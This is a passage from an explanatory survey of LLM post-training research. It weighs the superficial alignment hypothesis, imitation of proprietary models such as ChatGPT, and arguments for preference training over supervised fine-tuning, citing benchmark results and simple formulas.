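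LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in six out of ten test conversations the model stopped following instructions within three turns. The authors added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained a new version from the base model. The share of turns rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small sample, and the authors did the grading themselves, but the drop in failures is too large to attribute to chance.

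LIMA did poorly on requests that specified the structure of an answer, such as a summary in bullet points, and adding a few examples again helped. After training on six examples of this kind, it could write a marketing plan with the sections the user had asked for, although none of the examples was a marketing plan.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model how conversations work. LLaMA must have learned this in pretraining, from the many conversations on the web, and the new examples only elicited what it had already learned. Zhou and colleagues generalise this explanation as the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

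A subdistribution is a part of the range of texts the base model can produce, such as helpful answers rather than sarcastic forum replies. According to the hypothesis, tuning does little more than make helpful answers the usual continuation. A small set of examples should then be enough, as LIMA seemed to confirm.

But results from a small dataset only support conclusions about the abilities that the dataset brought out. LIMA's evaluation relied on human and model judgments of its answers and included no tests with known right answers, so it could not show whether 1,000 examples bring out all of a base model's mathematical ability or whether more tuning could add to it.

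### Aligning a base model by prompt alone

If tuning only selects a format, a good prompt might do the same job without changing the model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much tuning changes a model's output. They had Llama-2-chat, an assistant that Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each point in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token Llama-2-chat wrote next.

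The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "Remember" and "sorry", and they were more common near the start of an answer. The two models usually agreed on the tokens that carried an answer's facts. Two models trained with SFT, a later version of Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, differed from their base models on a similarly small share of tokens. By this measure, RLHF had not changed Llama-2 more deeply than SFT had changed the other two base models.

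Counting tokens understates the change, though. The base model predicted each token from the tuned model's answer up to that point, which made agreement more likely. A rare token can also determine the rest of the answer. Lin and colleagues class both "sorry" and "Here" as stylistic, but if someone asks for help with a crime, an answer that begins with one will be very different from an answer that begins with the other.

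URIAL, a prompting method, puts a short description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges before the user's question. The samples concern types of renewable energy, how a detective can lawfully obtain a confession, and how to torture a friend who stole money, which the sample answer politely declines to explain. The prompt takes 1,011 tokens. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers out of five for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT rated their safety. With this prompt, the untuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored higher than the tuned versions their developers had released.

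Those results did not hold up well on MT-Bench, the test with follow-up questions on which Vicuna had done less well. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models, each prompted with URIAL, to the versions tuned by their developers. The tuned version had the higher average score in all nine cases.

| Base model | Lin and colleagues: URIAL | Lin and colleagues: tuned | MT-Bench: URIAL | MT-Bench: tuned |
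|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The ratings out of five made it hard to tell good assistants apart. GPT-4 scored only about 4.8, barely more than a prompted 7-billion-parameter model. On MT-Bench, the gap was small for the models Lin and colleagues used to make their case, but much wider for newer, stronger ones.

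Follow-up questions account for much of the gap. The GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on opening questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. URIAL's samples are all single exchanges, as LIMA's examples were at first. When Zhao and colleagues extended the samples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

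Some of their other experiments support the hypothesis. On opening questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with URIAL's. When they removed the questions from the examples and left only the answers, it still scored 6.83. When they paired the questions with answers to unrelated kinds of task, the score fell to 3.73. The model seems to have used the examples mainly as a guide to what an answer should look like.

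Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT using the same sets of three to 4,000 examples. With high-quality data, the two did about equally well on opening questions, but SFT did much better on follow-ups. Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after ten to 30. So a prompt can replace a little SFT for simple requests, but it is a poor substitute for a developer's full tuning, which often includes RLHF. Lin and colleagues did not recommend prompting as a general replacement for tuning, and thought that mathematics, coding and agents might still need tuning.

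### Whether more tuning data improves ability

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim about quantity on tasks with answers that can be checked. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, following instructions, and questions that require combining two facts. Scores kept rising, and they fitted a power law:

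$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The formula gives 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for the full 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66}$, or 1.35.

The law can hold only over a limited range, since it would put this model's score above 100% at about 280,000 examples. The benefit of more data also varied widely between tasks. In coding, ten times as much data raised the same model's score by only a tenth, which is much closer to what Zhou and colleagues would expect.

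To see what the model was learning, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the model's errors by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis implies, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. An evaluation based mainly on the form of the answers would have missed most of the improvement.

They also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of test problems right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers to the same problems, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. This weakens Zhou and colleagues' preference-based case, because an LLM judge may favour a chatty answer that is wrong. On the questions that combine two facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the copy tuned for the task, which was also more accurate.

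The score might have risen because the 7,500 problems taught Llama to reason, or because they made it use more reliably what it had already learned. The evidence that tuning can teach facts is clearer. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, then asked questions that required combining each event with another fact. The base model's score rose from 12% to 37%, and that of a copy that had first practised such questions rose from 27% to 55%. SFT can therefore add knowledge that the model can use, which refutes the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had made the weaker claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

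### How much of alignment is superficial

Another test makes only a shallow change to the base model and measures how much of a tuned model's behaviour this reproduces. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze everything in Llama-2 except this final layer, then trained the layer to reproduce Llama-2-chat's token probabilities. They call what the layer can learn "superficial knowledge" because the layer can change the choice of words but not the earlier processing.

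| Version of Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers | Toxicity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 |
| SFT on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 0.86 |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 0.00 |
| New final layer only | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |

The new final layer was enough to remove toxic answers, but in mathematics it recovered only 58% of Llama-2-chat's improvement, averaged across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. For truthfulness the average was 78%, but the two models differed widely. The smaller one nearly matched Llama-2-chat, while the larger one scored 55% against Llama-2-chat's 71%.

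One of the paper's examples shows how the shallow change fell short. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new layer, it set out the calculation step by step and got each part right, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. Llama-2-chat gave the correct total, 694, which is a difference of only one digit in a count of tokens.

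Chen and colleagues also make a comparison that *LIMA* did not, between a model tuned on LIMA's examples and Llama-2-chat, an RLHF model with the same base. The model tuned on LIMA's examples did far worse on every measure in the table. Its toxicity score is unsurprising, since only 13 of the examples deal with malicious or toxic requests. But Llama-2-chat had both RLHF and much more SFT, and the experiment does not show which of them produced the gains.

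### Defining "superficial" by the length of a program

These studies count different things: examples, tokens that changed, layers that a developer may retrain. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common measure, which is the amount of information someone must add to a model to make it good at a task. They define this as the length of the shortest program that does the job:

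$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, and $\theta$ is the model, which the program $P$ can use without adding to its own length. $P_\theta$ is the program running with access to the model. The program must contain everything else it uses, such as a prompt, SFT examples or extra parameters. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

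No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work. The length of any such program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. They tried prompts, SFT on small sets of compressed examples, and LoRA.

The study's main example uses Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. With a program of 151 kilobytes, it solved 78.4% of GSM8K problems. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, over 400,000 times as much as the program. Even a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for 72.2%, and most of that program was ordinary code. Without any adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Since 545 bytes is too small to hold a course in arithmetic, most of the ability must have been in the model already.

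This helps to reconcile the earlier findings. A short program can reach a good score, but a better score takes much more information, which is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject the restriction of superficial changes to the final layer. They see no reason for it, and retraining that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

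They then compared base models with post-trained versions, which include all the tuning a developer does after pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. The post-trained version gained little from a program longer than about 10,000 bits, which is about 500 times shorter. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as "use only lowercase", the program could be about 2,500 times shorter. Post-training had already made most of the changes that the base model needed the longer program to make.

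Post-training also raised the best scores the researchers could reach. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, the best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. So post-training did more than make existing performance easier to obtain, at least with the programs they tried. It had included training data for both tests, which could explain some of the effect. Olmo's post-training also went far beyond SFT on 1,000 examples, since it used 45 billion tokens and included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.

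### Does "superficial" mean that SFT is enough?

The superficial alignment hypothesis does not show that SFT alone can match RLHF, because RLHF can be superficial too. In the earlier example about the moon, RLHF only raised the probability of a reply the model could already give. The hypothesis is true in that example, but SFT alone could not have identified the best reply. The hypothesis concerns where good answers come from, and developers still need a way to identify them.

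Even if the hypothesis were false, SFT could still be adequate. All the gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured, including the new knowledge, came from SFT. Their results are evidence against stopping at 1,000 examples, but they did not test RLHF. LIMO and s1 later revived the idea that a few good examples are enough, this time for harder mathematics, by using SFT on small sets of worked solutions.

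A short program can also be hard to find. The code for a six-digit lock contains only about 20 bits of information, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Their LoRA programs for mathematics have few parameters, but the researchers used 395,000 practice problems to find the right values. Similarly, the change that makes a base model a good assistant could be small and still take many human comparisons to find. LIMA's developers searched for that change by writing and selecting examples by hand, and they name the effort this took as the main limitation of their approach.

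## The view that imitation copies style and not ability

If a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, as Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA*, then training LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers should give it ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues) reported roughly this result in May 2023, the same month as *LIMA*. Seven of its eight authors had built Koala, one of the imitation models that seemed to rival ChatGPT, so they were partly criticising their own work.

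"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that imitation models pick up ChatGPT's style, such as the layout, length and tone of its answers, but gain almost none of its ability. It also argues that people who rate the answers often fail to notice this.

### More imitation data or a better base model

Gudibande and colleagues gathered their main training set from the web, without paying OpenAI. They took about 50,000 examples from ShareGPT after removing repeated queries and non-English conversations. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published comparison of human and chatbot writing, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers with ChatGPT bots. Across the study, they fine-tuned models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The base models were OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion.

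This let the team compare two ways of improving an imitation model, training the same base model on more of ChatGPT's answers or using a larger base model. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team also used tests with known right answers: MMLU, HumanEval (short programs that must run correctly) and Natural Questions (factual questions about subjects covered by Wikipedia).

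Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, as in the tests of Koala and LIMA, so ChatGPT may still have won more often than it lost.

The team had also removed coding and non-English prompts, because crowdworkers could not check the answers reliably. These made up 30% of a sample of 50 ShareGPT queries that the team sorted by hand. The 70% figure therefore excludes coding, where Vicuna's developers had found their model weak.

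More imitation data barely raised crowdworkers' ratings, which soon levelled off. On MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than untuned LLaMA, and on some tests it got worse as the data grew. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores. Crowdworkers must therefore have noticed some differences in ability, but not enough to see how far the imitation models still fell short of ChatGPT.

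### Broad and targeted imitation

The team also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single task. They gave ChatGPT sample questions and answers from Natural Questions, starting from a set of ten, and asked it to write similar ones with answers of a few words. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the 6,000 examples this produced. A useful way to express the results is the share of the gap between base model and teacher that the student closed:

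$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}$$

A student that matches its teacher closes 100% of the gap, and one that does worse than its own base model gets a negative percentage.

The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added a second task, summarizing news articles. Each summary was scored by how many words it shared with a reference summary. The targeted data for this task were ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 Reddit passages.

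| Model | Natural Questions | Gap closed | News summaries | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 17 | – | 22.1 | – |
| 7B, broad data | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| 7B, targeted data | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 20 | – | 27.3 | – |
| 13B, broad data | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| 13B, targeted data | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | 39.9 | – |

Broad imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on factual questions from 20 to 15, while targeted imitation raised it from 20 to 27. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concludes that imitation works for tasks that the training data covers well, and that copying ChatGPT broadly would need a far larger and more varied dataset than anyone had.

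Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because broad data improved the summaries and not the programs, even though eight of the 50 ShareGPT queries in the team's sample were about coding and only two were about summarising. The 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much on summaries from broad data as from targeted data. A more likely reason is that the article supplies the facts for a summary, whereas a factual question does not supply the facts for its answer, so for summaries the student mainly has to learn what a good one looks like.

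Targeted imitation may not have transferred much knowledge either. A set of 6,000 generated questions can cover only a few of the facts on the test. Most of the rise from 20 to 27 probably came from facts LLaMA had already learned in pretraining and now output in the right form.

### How closely the students copied ChatGPT's style

To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt can vary, they also compared two sets of ChatGPT answers with each other. This comparison gives a rough upper limit on how similar an imitation model's answers could be to ChatGPT's.

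| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
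| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The imitation models closed between 77% and 100% of the gap in style with the model they imitated, but the same kind of broad data made them worse at factual questions. Their tone changed fastest. After 20 million tokens, nearly all their answers sounded authoritative but were no more likely to be right. The models also became less toxic.

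One of the paper's examples is a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT gave an overview, listed some differences and closed with a summary. It explained, mostly correctly, that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, whose estimates make training more stable. The imitation model's answer had the same three parts and the same confident tone, but it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for every action. REINFORCE needs no critic, and the paper labels the whole answer inaccurate. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject could not easily have chosen between the two answers.

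Wang and colleagues found a similar split between preference and correctness in June 2023. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a mixture of human-written data and GPT outputs, and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the human-written data alone. With GPT-4 as the judge, the small model had the higher win rate against Davinci003, 48.6% to 43.4%. The team also asked 18 researchers and students whether each answer met the request without significant errors or repetition. By that standard the large model seemed to do better. Across the team's 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate rose with the number of different tokens in an answer, with a correlation of 0.96.

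### Tests on which imitation did raise ability

The strongest evidence against the view that imitation copies only style comes from Vicuna's developers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which introduced MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Vicuna on different amounts of ShareGPT data. The smallest set had 3,000 conversations, which they chose by grouping longer GPT-4 conversations by similarity and taking the most typical one from each group. A second set had only the first exchange of every conversation, and the largest had every conversation in full.

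| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench (GPT-4's rating out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8M | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first exchanges | 184M | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370M | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B, all data | 370M | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0 | 7.94 |

As Gudibande and colleagues would predict, the 3,000 selected conversations closed 62% of the gap to GPT-3.5 in GPT-4's ratings, and 77 times as much data added almost nothing. In contrast, MMLU scores barely rose with the small set, then rose another ten points with the larger one, closing 34% of the gap in total. At 13 billion parameters, the MMLU gain was smaller, at five points or 22% of the gap.

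Both studies found that ratings and ability can diverge, but their findings differ on the effect of more data. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, more imitation data improved the student models' ability, but the ratings did not reflect the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also measured gains from ShareGPT data, on a wider range of tests:

| Test | LLaMA 13B | After training on ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
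|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| School mathematics | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| Programs that must run | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |
| Big-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −146% |

"How Far Can Camels Go?" replied directly to Gudibande and colleagues. It agreed that existing datasets did not produce models close to the best proprietary ones, but argued that imitation data could bring significant improvements if it covered enough different skills. Its mixture of human and GPT data kept the TyDiQA score at 45.6 and raised the school mathematics score to 40.5. This is only partly evidence for imitation, because training on human-written reasoning steps alone had produced almost the same mathematics score.

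These results refute the claim that imitation adds no ability, but they support the advice to work on base models. On the four tests where ShareGPT data helped, it closed at most 27% of the gap. The untuned 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored higher than the ShareGPT-trained 13-billion-parameter model on all five tests. The scores were 36.0 to 27.0 in mathematics and 42.8 to 34.1 in coding.

### Why the results conflict

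The student models in the two MMLU experiments were trained differently. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on up to 370 million tokens for three passes, while Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens for one pass, a sevenfold difference in the amount of training. The data, learning rates and other settings also differed. The extra training could plausibly explain the higher MMLU scores, but neither team varied these factors one at a time, so this has not been established.

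The two studies scored coding differently. Wang and colleagues gave a model credit if any of ten attempts at a program worked, while Gudibande and colleagues counted single attempts. A student model could improve on the first measure without improving much on the second.

Scoring may also explain part of the fall on Natural Questions. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches one on a list. A student model trained to chat may answer "It was Frank Sinatra" where the list has "Frank Sinatra", and be marked wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), in which people marked several models' answers by hand, found that such matching severely underestimates accuracy. Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the listed ones only in form.

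The error from word matching also varies between models. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), human markers accepted 70.3% of GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions and 63.0% of ChatGPT's. Word matching accepted 50.7% and 57.9%, which reversed their order. A five-point difference between untuned LLaMA and its imitation version could easily arise this way.

Gudibande and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prompt that contained three examples with very short answers and asked for one or two words at most. But they also marked the user's and the model's turns as in the chat data, which would have encouraged a conversational reply. The answers in the targeted training data were only a few words long. Some of the advantage of targeted imitation may therefore come from format rather than ability, and a count of exact matches cannot separate the two.

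The same doubt applies to the steep fall on TyDiQA, where the score also depends on overlap with a short reference answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its ability in other languages because most of the datasets were almost entirely in English, and both explanations could be right.

Format does not explain the flat MMLU scores as easily. Gudibande and colleagues counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the wording of its reply did not affect the score.

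*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* acknowledges some limitations. ChatGPT's pretraining data may have included the test questions, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate its lead over the imitation models. The study also used simple methods to collect data, and better ones might work with fewer examples.

The 2024 version of "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" has a softer conclusion than the original. The first abstract called imitation "a false promise" without qualification, while the second accepts that it "can be useful for training models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs". The first version also argued that matching ChatGPT by imitation would require enormous datasets, which the second changes to "may require". The 2024 version still claims that broad imitation brought no improvement on any benchmark the team measured, which is hard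 to reconcile with its own results for news summaries.

### Orca and richer explanations

In *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) accepted that earlier imitation models had copied style but not reasoning, but they blamed the training data, arguing that a student model has little to learn from short answers alone. They asked OpenAI's models to explain their answers, for example by thinking step by step, and trained LLaMA 13B on about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4.

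Orca scored about 50% on Big-Bench Hard, roughly the same as ChatGPT and more than double Vicuna-13B's score. These tasks have right answers, so a confident tone could not have produced the result. The result is good evidence that the content of the teacher's answers matters, although Orca also had far more training data than Vicuna.

The claim that Orca matches ChatGPT is weaker. In the test, the models had to answer without worked examples or a prompt to reason step by step. When Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT three worked examples with reasoning, it scored 66.1% on Big-Bench Hard. Their version of the test was not identical, but the difference suggests that Orca had matched ChatGPT only when ChatGPT was performing below its best. Orca also scored lower than ChatGPT on a collection of professional and academic exams.

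Microsoft's follow-up, *Orca 2*, argued in November 2023 that too much emphasis on imitation could hold small models back. Its developers wanted the student model to learn which problem-solving method suited each task, even if the teacher model would have used a different one. Training on a teacher's reasoning has since become much more common, especially from 2025 on.

### Whether RLHF would have closed the gap

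Gudibande and colleagues did not train any model with RLHF. ChatGPT differed from their imitation models in its base model, its fine-tuning data and its use of RLHF, so the comparison alone cannot show which of these caused the gap. They attribute the gap to the base model, arguing that pretraining had given ChatGPT far more knowledge and that a little fine-tuning could not make up for this. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation set contained.

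Their evidence for this is limited, since they had only three base models, and GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in much more than size. Wang and colleagues' results are more convincing. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B and LLaMA-2 7B on the same mixture and got nearly identical average scores, 45.2 and 45.7. LLaMA-2 was pretrained on twice as much text, which made up for having about half the parameters. The mixture also helped less as the base model improved, raising MMLU by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.0 at 13 billion, 3.1 at 30 billion and only 0.5 at 65 billion.

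If the base model was the main obstacle, it would also have limited RLHF on LLaMA 13B, which would have started from the same knowledge. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" is therefore evidence against matching ChatGPT cheaply from a weaker base model, but it leaves open whether SFT is worse than RLHF. The paper mentions that using ChatGPT for RLHF feedback might have improved its results.

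*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* favours SFT in one respect. It predicts that a group with a base model as good as another group's can easily copy the behaviour of that group's assistant without paying for expensive fine-tuning data. The paper could not test this on ChatGPT because no open base model at the time was as strong as OpenAI's.

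## The view that preference training supplies what demonstrations cannot

Defenders of RLHF expect it would have improved LLaMA more than Gudibande and colleagues' imitation training did. They argue that people can judge answers they could not write, that a model needs to practice on its own outputs and learn which answers are bad, and that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up.

### Judging an answer is easier than writing one

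A contractor who cannot write a good sonnet may still be able to say which of two sonnets is better. SFT can use only what the contractor writes, while preference training can use their judgement, which may be much better than their writing. Computer scientists call this difference between the ability to produce and the ability to judge a generation–verification gap.

DPO already learns from comparisons directly, so the gap does not by itself explain why developers would want reinforcement learning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) treat this as a puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because RLHF passes the comparisons through a reward model, which can lose information but cannot add any. The assistant then generates new responses, but the reward model scores them, so they add no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward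 model and the assistant can represent the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

In their experiments, however, using a separate reward model worked better. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise posts. One version learned by DPO directly from human comparisons. For the other, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 summaries that the summarising model had written for each prompt, and DPO then used the best and worst as a pair. This online version had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and the lead stayed about the same with less human data. A model already trained with ordinary DPO also improved after an online round that used no further human comparisons.

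Swamy and colleagues explain the lead by arguing that good responses are easier to recognise than to produce. In a maze, for example, checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule for recognising good responses from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then search for responses that satisfy it. DPO has to learn how to produce good responses directly from the same comparisons. Consistent with this explanation, reward models much smaller than the assistant picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the assistant's size.

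If the explanation is right, the lead should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the online round added about one point to the win rate. In the second, they replaced the judge's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A reward model can predict that score well only if it has in effect memorised the references, in which case it could also write the summaries. The online round added nothing on this task, although the model could still improve, since additional training with ordinary DPO helped a little.

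These experiments cover a single task and compare two ways of learning from preferences, neither of which is SFT alone. Swamy and colleagues also expect the lead to vanish once there is enough data to determine the right response everywhere. The more serious objection is that people recognise which answer looks better, even if it is wrong. Crowdworkers who compared imitation models with ChatGPT often could not tell that a confident answer was incorrect. The argument is therefore strong for clarity, tone and brevity, which readers can judge from the text itself, and weak for facts they would have to look up.

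### Errors that build up as the model writes

During SFT, a model learns to predict each token from the preceding tokens of a response it did not write, but in use it continues its own text. Once it makes a mistake, the text so far may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Jiang and colleagues point out that SFT shares this weakness with behaviour cloning, the same method used in robotics and game playing. Ross and Bagnell analysed the problem in those fields in 2010.

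Suppose that a task has $T$ steps and that the model makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is on familiar ground. In the worst case it never recovers, so a mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

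If the model recovers at once, each mistake spoils a single step, so the expected number of spoiled steps is $\varepsilon T$. With a mistake rate of one in a thousand and 500 steps, that is half a step, compared with up to 125 in the worst case. Doubling the number of steps doubles the first figure and quadruples the worst case.

Training on its own outputs can bring a model close to the smaller number if it can recover from its mistakes. The model acts, an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the model trains on those corrections. RLHF is a weaker form of this because it scores the model's own responses, including the mistakes, but does not provide what the model should have written.

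The worst case applies to language models more in some tasks than in others. A wrong sum early in a calculation usually ruins the answer, but a clumsy sentence in an essay rarely ruins the next paragraph. Swamy and colleagues doubt that the usual argument for practice applies to language models, because a model cannot delete tokens it has already written. It can, however, write that its last claim was wrong and continue from there, which in prose serves much the same purpose as deleting it.

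The quadratic bound is also loose for a model that fits its data closely. When the SFT loss is summed over the whole response, its excess over the lowest possible value is the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model's responses. If that total is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the chance of any given fault, such as a false claim somewhere in the response, is within $\sqrt{0.02/2}$, or 10 percentage points, of its rate in the demonstrations. This limit already accounts for errors compounding across the response. But such a small total is hard to achieve for long answers. An excess of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and the inequality then gives a limit above 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

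Even where errors compound, the remedy is to train the model on its own outputs, which does not require human preferences. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, argue that this method is optimal when the expert's feedback is noisy. Compounding error therefore counts against SFT on a fixed set of responses, but it does not favour RLHF over other methods that train on the model's own outputs.

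### Learning which answers are wrong

SFT raises the probability of the response in the training set and lowers everything else, with no distinction between a near miss and nonsense. RLHF scores whatever the model writes. The difference corresponds to two directions of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. For a target distribution $p$ and a model $\pi$, they are

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

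The forward divergence averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the model gives a low probability to something in the data. SFT minimises it, with the demonstrations as the target. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own responses, so it is large when the model writes things that the target makes unlikely. RLHF minimises this one, and its target is the optimum $\pi^*$ from the example about the moon, because the RLHF objective can be rewritten as

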